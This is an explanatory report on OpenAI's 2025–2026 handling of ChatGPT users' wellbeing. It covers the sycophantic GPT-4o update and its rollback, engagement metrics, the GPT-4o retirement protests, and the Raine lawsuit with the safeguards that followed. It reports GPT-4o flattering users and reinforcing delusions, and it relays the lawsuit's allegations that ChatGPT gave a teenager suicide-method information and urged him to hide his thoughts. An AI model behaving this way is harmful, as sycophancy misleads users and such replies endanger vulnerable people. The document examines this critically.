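# OpenAI's 2025 wellbeing safeguards and its promise to "treat adults like adults"

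## What OpenAI said ChatGPT should aim for

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Hundreds of millions of people use it, mostly for work, study and everyday questions, though some use it for company or personal advice. In 2025 OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would serve users' long-term wellbeing rather than hold their attention, and that adults could use it as they wished. These promises conflict when an adult wants something from ChatGPT that is bad for them.

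A user might ask ChatGPT "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and want a yes or a no. OpenAI has to choose whether to train ChatGPT to give a verdict or ask questions back before it knows anything about that user.

The user's *stated wish* is what they ask for in the moment, here a verdict. Their *wish on reflection* is what they would endorse after thinking it over. Someone who asks at midnight after a quarrel may be glad a week later that ChatGPT didn't tell them to leave, though many people would still want a straight answer. *Long-term wellbeing* is how a person's life goes over time, including their health, their relationships and their control over their own time. It can differ from both wishes, since a person can think hard, decide to stay, and be unhappy for years.

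*Paternalism* means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Holding back the verdict is mildly paternalistic if OpenAI's reason is that people are better off working out such things for themselves. If the reason is that ChatGPT has heard only one side of the story and would be guessing, it isn't paternalism, though the user sees the same reply.

Of these, a company can directly observe only the stated wish. It has to guess the rest from clicks, ratings, time spent and return visits, and OpenAI guessed badly in the spring of 2025.

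### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI released in May 2024, already had a reputation for warmth. On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model, and over the weekend users began posting examples of its absurd flattery. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) described a screenshot of a user claiming to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o's reply began "That's incredibly powerful." Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of telling them what is true or useful. OpenAI had already ruled it out in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

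OpenAI published two post-mortems. The more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Although a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, a thumbs-up shows only that a reply pleased someone when they read it, and people are often pleased by agreement.

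OpenAI believed that the new signal, changes to memory and more recent training data had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's testing missed the problem because none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, where a small share of users gets it and the company compares their reactions. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the user data, and later said that was the wrong call. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, offered a guess that fits these results. She suggested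 that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, and that people only come to hate the flattery once every answer has it.

OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

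The shorter post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the company's focus on "short-term feedback." As remedies, OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. The second remedy defers more to the user's reaction in the moment, even though the first means trusting that reaction less.

### What OpenAI knew about heavy use

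A month before the bad update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of "affective use", or use that involves emotional engagement. The studies measured something closer to wellbeing than thumbs-up ratings do.

For the first, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, with no human reading them. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of its users. They also collected 4,076 survey replies. For most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users, most classifiers found their signs in fewer than 1% of conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations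 for a few people. Over three months, the rates stayed stable or fell for most heavy users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in those people's lives explained the rise.

In the second study, a randomized trial, researchers recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. By the end, participants were on average a little less lonely but also socialized less. The tenth who used ChatGPT most fared worst, with significant falls in socializing and rises in dependence and problematic use.

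The trial doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants choose how much time to spend. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how the same people would have fared over the four weeks without it. Phang and colleagues reported some advantages for voice over text after adjusting for time spent, but time spent may depend on which version a person got, and adjusting for it loses some of the protection against bias that randomization provides. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in a revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the full report on the trial, that the assigned conditions had no significant effects and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

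In a joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the two teams called emotional engagement with ChatGPT rare. They also warned that platform-wide averages may not show its effects because it is concentrated in a small group of users. Both studies left out anyone who reported being under 18. By the end of March, OpenAI knew that its heaviest users were, on average, doing worse than the rest, but it didn't know why.

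### The statement of 4 August 2025

OpenAI set out its aims in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), days before it replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5. The company wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe "for the long haul".

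The post announced one change that took effect the same day, a pop-up during long sessions that read, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user could press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping.

OpenAI offered no evidence that such reminders work. In 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, Zac Hall was sceptical of them without seeing data, and research in related settings is thin and not very encouraging. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), 16 young adults tried four ways of taking a break, and nine ranked a plain reminder with a countdown last. Some called it monotonous and easy to ignore. In *FocusBuddy* (2026), where a virtual pet on a water bottle prompted 20 desk workers to look after themselves, eight complained of prompts that arrived while they were concentrating. They mostly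 wanted better timing rather than no prompts, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing of its reminders. Both studies are tiny, and neither involved people who were attached to the thing interrupting them.

Laws in New York and California require a different reminder, that the chatbot isn't human. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee paper *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that the evidence doesn't support the idea that people who remember this will become less attached. A break prompt doesn't tell users what they are talking to, so the criticism doesn't apply directly, but it is still a reason to want data before trusting a reminder because it sounds sensible.

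In its August post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't tell a user whether to break up with their boyfriend, but should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The company called this approach "guiding—not deciding" and said the new behaviour would arrive soon. The approach assumes that what users would want on reflection matters more than what they ask for. 9to5Mac objected that users who dislike a reply can keep prompting until they get a different one. If so, the policy is a default rather than a prohibition. That makes it less paternalistic but also less protective, because a determined user can still get a verdict, perhaps even one who asked in the worst state of mind.

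OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", which the company described as rare. But OpenAI had put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week that spring, so even a failure that affected one in 10,000 of them would reach 50,000 people. The company said it was building tools to detect distress and point people to help. It had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics, or scoring guides, for judging long conversations, and it was assembling an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI needs a way to score a fault before it can block a launch over it, so the rubrics at least address the gap exposed in April.

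The post ends with a test that takes a relative's point of view: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" A sister would feel reassured to learn that ChatGPT had told her brother to get some sleep and see a doctor, whether or not he wanted to hear it. His own wishes count only as far as she respects them. The test seems reasonable as a standard for looking after people in distress, but it gives very little guidance on what an adult may ask for and get.

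### Do return visits measure benefit?

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people come back to a tool that helps them and some of them eventually pay, so the company earns more by helping more. This is surely right for much of what people do with ChatGPT. Someone who got a clear explanation of their lab results is more likely to bring the next set than someone who got nonsense.

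But daily return and subscriptions also measure engagement, only over a longer period than minutes per session. A person may come back because ChatGPT flatters them or because they have stopped calling their friends, and using it for ten minutes every night would still make it look consistently useful. Good help can also make further help unnecessary, as when a user learns to handle a difficult boss and stops asking how. Break reminders don't address any of these problems, since they can shorten a session without affecting whether the user returns the next day.

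*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, provides some evidence that continued use is a poor guide to whether users are better off. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. It didn't predict whether people would keep using the service, but the intensity of their early interaction did. Each step up the intensity scale was associated with nearly double the odds of still using the service at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). The study is observational and covers a companion app rather than ChatGPT.

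The most direct evidence comes from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) conducted for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025, under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions of the April update to a handful, and a sycophantic version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that it felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going.

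This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August argument that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, because here return visits favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days as harmful. The claim about daily return comes from anonymous sources, but OpenAI's own post-mortem supports the general account. It lists usage patterns among the things A/B tests measure, and in it OpenAI concedes that it gave positive user signals more weight than its testers' doubts.

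The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". That version remained the default through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation are those prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population.

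OpenAI deserves credit for shipping GPT-5, which was less validating, although some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was asking staff to raise a number that flattery had helped to raise six months earlier, though the target doesn't prove that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, replied that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and repeated that return visits show it is useful.

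In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025 it was planning to relax that ban. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

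In January 2026, Fidji Simo announced in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the company would test advertisements for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. The post stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said OpenAI would put user trust and experience above revenue. The August argument had relied on subscriptions, and a subscriber pays the same for one conversation a month as for a hundred. Advertising revenue tends to rise with the number of conversations. Simo's promise covers time spent but doesn't mention daily users, so OpenAI could keep it and still train ChatGPT to bring people back every day.

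Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the advertisements, made a similar complaint in February 2026. NDTV reported that Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow the principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building strong incentives to override its own rules. Hitzig added that OpenAI was reportedly already optimizing for daily active users. That last claim repeats press reports, so it isn't independent evidence of what happened inside the company, but the worry about incentives doesn't depend on it.

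## The removal of GPT-4o and the users who objected

On 7 August 2025, three days after publishing its aims for ChatGPT, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most of its users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the release notes, which listed eight older models that would be removed immediately. Conversations started with GPT-4o would reopen in GPT-5. Ordinary users got no notice, though developers could still use the old models through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

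Users complained on Reddit, including in a question session that OpenAI held there. On 8 August Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user had it back in the menu, and Altman promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Lawler, Heath and Field of The Verge quoted another promise, that GPT-5 would become "warmer" but "not as annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o.

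OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for users who paid $20 a month. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* complained that this left many vulnerable people "in the lurch". The fee is hard to defend on grounds of wellbeing, because it kept GPT-4o from the poorest vulnerable people even if the model was good for them, and left those who could pay unprotected if the model was bad for them.

In an interview the following week, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Heath asked Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, whether OpenAI had dropped the old models to save money. Turley said no. He said the aim was simplicity, because most people found it overwhelming to choose among models. OpenAI had kept the old models on the $200 Pro plan, where it expected to find its most committed users, and hadn't realized how many of those users were on cheaper plans. Turley called the removal "a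 miss" and promised to warn users before any future retirement of GPT-4o. He said he would "love to keep it around" if OpenAI found no major reason to retire it.

### What the objectors said they had lost

Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to get in the way of their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, as saying that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life."

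Users on X protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and marked it for ten themes. About 27% of posts showed relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% showed instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on it as a tool. About 6% showed both, and most posts were marked for none of the ten themes.

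The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. Lai's codebook lists feeling valued and understood under instrumental dependency, and 143 posts received that code, while only 55 received the productivity code. Still, some people had clearly lost a tool they used for work, including one who described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice as a "huge blow". Others saw the model as a particular individual. A user who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who thinks this way can't move Rui to another company's chatbot, and Lai found few posts about switching.

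Users also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent". Lai used word lists to classify posts and test whether this complaint went together with demands about rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the rest. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of grief language. But the difference in rights language came mostly from 31 posts with words like "forced", about half of which also used it. This evidence is too weak to support Lai's claim that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst" of the protest, since people who write "forced" may simply be more likely to write "consent". The sample is also narrow. It covers 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts.

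*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to code the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its manner and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two reasons. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored. Users asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

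Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons but not the figures for demands. The check compared labels on 200 posts with those from four or five other models and one human coder, and agreement on the main categories was moderate to good. A campaign website, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, also presents an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same months. Wu may have ties to the movement, or the campaigners may have adopted Wu's figures. The posts come from people using a protest hashtag, so they can't show how the rest of GPT-4o's users felt.

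### Did the distress show unhealthy dependence?

Some observers saw users' grief as evidence against GPT-4o. Futurism's *To the Curb* described users who had developed an "attachment or even addiction" to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets #keep4o as a grief reaction, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was uneasy for a similar reason, writing that many of the private messages begging for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o".

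If warmth makes people defend a model whatever it does to them, their protest is no better than a thumbs-up as a sign that the model is good for them. But people also grieve when a good therapist closes their practice without warning. The main concern is *emotional reliance*, attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other relationships, duties or wellbeing, and distress alone doesn't show what the attachment displaced. Lai's coders looked for posts in which GPT-4o had taken the place of human company, and agreed on only 27, or 1.8%. This offers only limited reassurance, because few people volunteer such a thing in public and the coders often disagreed about which posts qualified.

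In Wu's data, 13% of the posts with demands objected to stigma, including portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. Remarks from inside OpenAI probably added to the resentment. In November 2025, the OpenAI employee roon called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon", in a post since deleted.

The better reply is that sudden removal itself does harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with questions about people's lives, but pointed out that anyone already relying on it for advice could experience the change as a sudden loss. This argument holds even if the attachment was unhealthy, because the most attached users would then also be the most fragile, giving OpenAI more reason to go slowly. The evidence for the harm is mostly testimony, though, as neither Lai nor Wu followed users over time.

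### Altman on what users "really want"

Late on 10 August, California time, Altman posted a reflection on X (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*) that he described as his current thinking and not yet OpenAI's official position. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows". He was apologizing to people who had lost a tool, but in the rest of the post he treated those who had lost a companion mainly as a source of concern.

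Altman wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot", and that OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in fragile users. He thought it fairly clear what to do in such extreme cases, but subtler ones worried him more. In those, OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want."

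Treating people as adults usually means letting them make their own decisions, even bad ones. In Altman's sentence, it means looking past what users ask for to what they would want on reflection, which someone has to work out. The principle therefore combines deference with paternalism. Users set the goal, since Altman writes of people's own goals and of their long-term wellbeing "however they define it", but OpenAI judges whether a request serves that goal.

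The extent of that power depends on what "pushing back" involves. If ChatGPT reminds a user that last month she wanted to stop texting her ex, but then helps her write the message anyway, there's little paternalism because the choice is still hers. But Altman wrote "ensure", and OpenAI can't ensure anything if the user is free to ignore the objection.

OpenAI can sometimes know what a user really wants. One of Altman's examples is a person who wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to. That person can say so and choose a daily limit, which still serves their wish even if they later resent it. Knowing what users want is much harder in his other example, where they may think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT although it has "unknowingly nudged" them away from their long-term wellbeing. These users would say they feel better if OpenAI asked, yet asking is one of the methods Altman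 proposes, since ChatGPT can talk to users about how they are doing with their goals. Anyone attached to GPT-4o would also have a reason to report that all was well if another answer might lose them access to the model.

Turley told Heath that usage and growth looked great in the days after the launch, while power users were furious, and that "the data might not actually show their sentiment adequately." OpenAI's usage figures did not reflect objections that people were making loudly in public, so they are unlikely to show what the same people would want after thinking it over.

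To learn whether the conversations leave people worse off, OpenAI would have to compare users over months or years with similar people who don't have such conversations. Even a good comparison would give only averages, which might justify a warning or a more cautious default but couldn't settle whether a particular widower is better off for talking to GPT-4o every evening. If he has thought about it and says he is, OpenAI can overrule him only by claiming to know something about his life that he doesn't, or by replacing his idea of a good life with its own, which Altman's phrase "however they define it" rules out.

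OpenAI could instead decline to make certain products, without claiming anything about what users really want. Turley came close to this when Heath read out messages from people who had lost their only friend. He said that being someone's "only and best friend" wasn't what he had wanted to build into ChatGPT, and called it "a side effect" worth studying. A company can defend a choice like that openly, even if users disagree with it.

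### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It repeated the principle of "treating adults like adults". OpenAI didn't argue that GPT-4o was bad for anyone, but Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* noted that the model was by then central to several lawsuits.

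Fifteen days is the heads-up Turley had promised, but it's a stretch to call it "plenty of notice". Platformer had asked in August for at least several months. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

Campaigners also disputed the 0.1% figure. In a petition of 2 February, they argued that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A share of all users therefore includes people who couldn't choose the model. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people, though OpenAI didn't say which total it was using. Low use is a fair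 reason to stop running an old model, but it doesn't measure how much the model matters to its remaining users.

Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, above the level of the previous August. A petition from April 2025 passed 20,000 signatures, and users gathered in an invitation-only Reddit community, r/4oforever. This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, less than two weeks later the company also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had presented as continuing GPT-4o's warmth.

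The campaigners' demands shrank over the year. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. The choice of version is awkward because OpenAI's late March 2025 update was among those that Altman had called too sycophantic. Once the weights were public, OpenAI also couldn't withdraw them or control how anyone used them. A promise to keep them would carry much less risk. Anthropic, a rival company, had made one in November 2025 for all its publicly released models. 量子位 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI still hadn't responded.

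Developers are now losing GPT-4o as well. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last standard text versions in the API on 14 January 2027. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it doesn't explain why it gave only three. In November users protested again, this time over GPT-5.6. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior and called the change "painful".

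## The Raine lawsuit and the protections that followed it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He died two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, so that update played no part in his case. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. In a similar case against Character.AI, the judge had let most of the family's claims proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

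In Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

The Raines argue that GPT-4o had a defective design, meaning that it was dangerous even when it worked as intended. They point to its memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and availability at any hour. #keep4o users later said they would miss some of these traits. The Raines also argue that OpenAI failed to warn people of dangers it knew about. They bring both claims under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and under negligence, which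 does. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm. The Raines allege that in 2022 OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to refuse outright when a user brought up self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the company allegedly told the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. The instructions still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations." They say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

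The new rule may not have caused that increase, since a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. Staying in the conversation is also a reasonable choice, because a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The Raines' better point is that OpenAI asked for two things that are hard to combine. A trained counsellor can keep someone talking without going along with what they say, but GPT-4o was known for agreeing with people, so it was poorly suited to this.

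### OpenAI's defence

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. The company said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, but conceded that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It explained that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks the rules after many more messages. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

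OpenAI answered the complaint in court on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of Adam's chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the filing, as reported by Claims Journal (2025), he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

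The 100 referrals help OpenAI less than they appear to, because the company had described in August how its model could point to a hotline early on and break the rules later. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, since the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the death of someone who was already at risk.

The argument about misuse seems weak insofar as it blames a 16-year-old in crisis for getting around the protections meant for him. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that a suicidal teenager might hide his intentions. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

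Outsiders couldn't test the claim about a "full reading" when OpenAI made it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal out of respect for privacy. In December OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

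### Safety routing

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. One of the plan's two main measures was safety routing, which passes a sensitive message to a more cautious model mid-conversation. OpenAI began testing it later that month.

Turley explained the routing in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may route the message to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The switch is temporary and is made separately for each message. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

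Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users. They had chosen that model and were paying for access to it, but ChatGPT could switch to another without asking when a conversation became personal. Someone who mentioned a dead parent might get a reply in a different manner and not know why. This is paternalistic, which may well be justified when a person is suicidal. It's much harder to justify for ordinary grief, and the trigger Turley described, "sensitive and emotional topics", covers both. A visible notice at each switch would have met part of the objection with little downside.

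The system also has to recognize which messages are sensitive, and OpenAI admitted on the day of the lawsuit that its classifiers could misjudge severity. Danger that builds slowly is harder to catch than a single alarming message. OpenAI was still working on this weakness nearly nine months later, in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update meant to pick up subtle signs of risk as they emerge over time.

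### Parental controls

The other measure, parental controls, launched on 29 September 2025. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, the parent can set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and manage settings such as those for sensitive content and data. The parent also gets an alert if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager may be in serious danger.

The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it later, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. The controls therefore work best in families where parents and children already talk to each other. They do nothing for a teenager who opens a second account or whose parents have never heard of the controls. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) but did not say how many families had linked accounts.

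The alerts respond most directly to the Raines' allegation that their son told a chatbot about his plans without their knowledge. OpenAI limits the alerts to a few high-risk situations and restricts what it shares. A lower threshold would catch more emergencies, but it would also send more false alarms and might drive teenagers to a chatbot that doesn't alert parents. An alert could also make things worse for teenagers who are in distress because of their parents.

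In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In February 2026 it announced a trusted contact feature for adults, which lets users name someone in advance whom OpenAI can notify. This is about as unpaternalistic as such a measure can be, since the adult decides whether anyone can be notified and who that is. It won't help adults who have nobody to name, who may need it most.

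### The under-18 rules and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has also added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. They call for extra caution about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. An update described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also bars the model from using romantic language with minors, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness.

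These rules forbid much of what the Raines call a design defect. Paternalism is easy to justify for a 16-year-old, and OpenAI now pairs its promise to "treat adults like adults" with one to "treat teens like teens". But the Model Spec only describes how a model should behave. Training has to produce that behaviour, and in April 2025 it produced a sycophantic model despite the rule against sycophancy.

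On 18 August 2026 OpenAI put the rules into a separate version of its product, ChatGPT for Teens. The company automatically places users there if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, so the protections no longer depend on a parent. However, a 15-year-old whom the system misclassifies as an adult gets the adult version.

Much of the new version is about schoolwork. If a teenager seems to want ChatGPT to do an assignment for them, it can steer them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions. Teenagers or parents can choose hours when Study Mode is on by default. OpenAI takes the same "guiding—not deciding" approach to break-ups, but it has a firmer basis for schoolwork, because students who practise recalling and explaining material tend to remember it longer. OpenAI also added alerts to parents about eating disorders and a warning before a teenager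 uploads a sensitive image.

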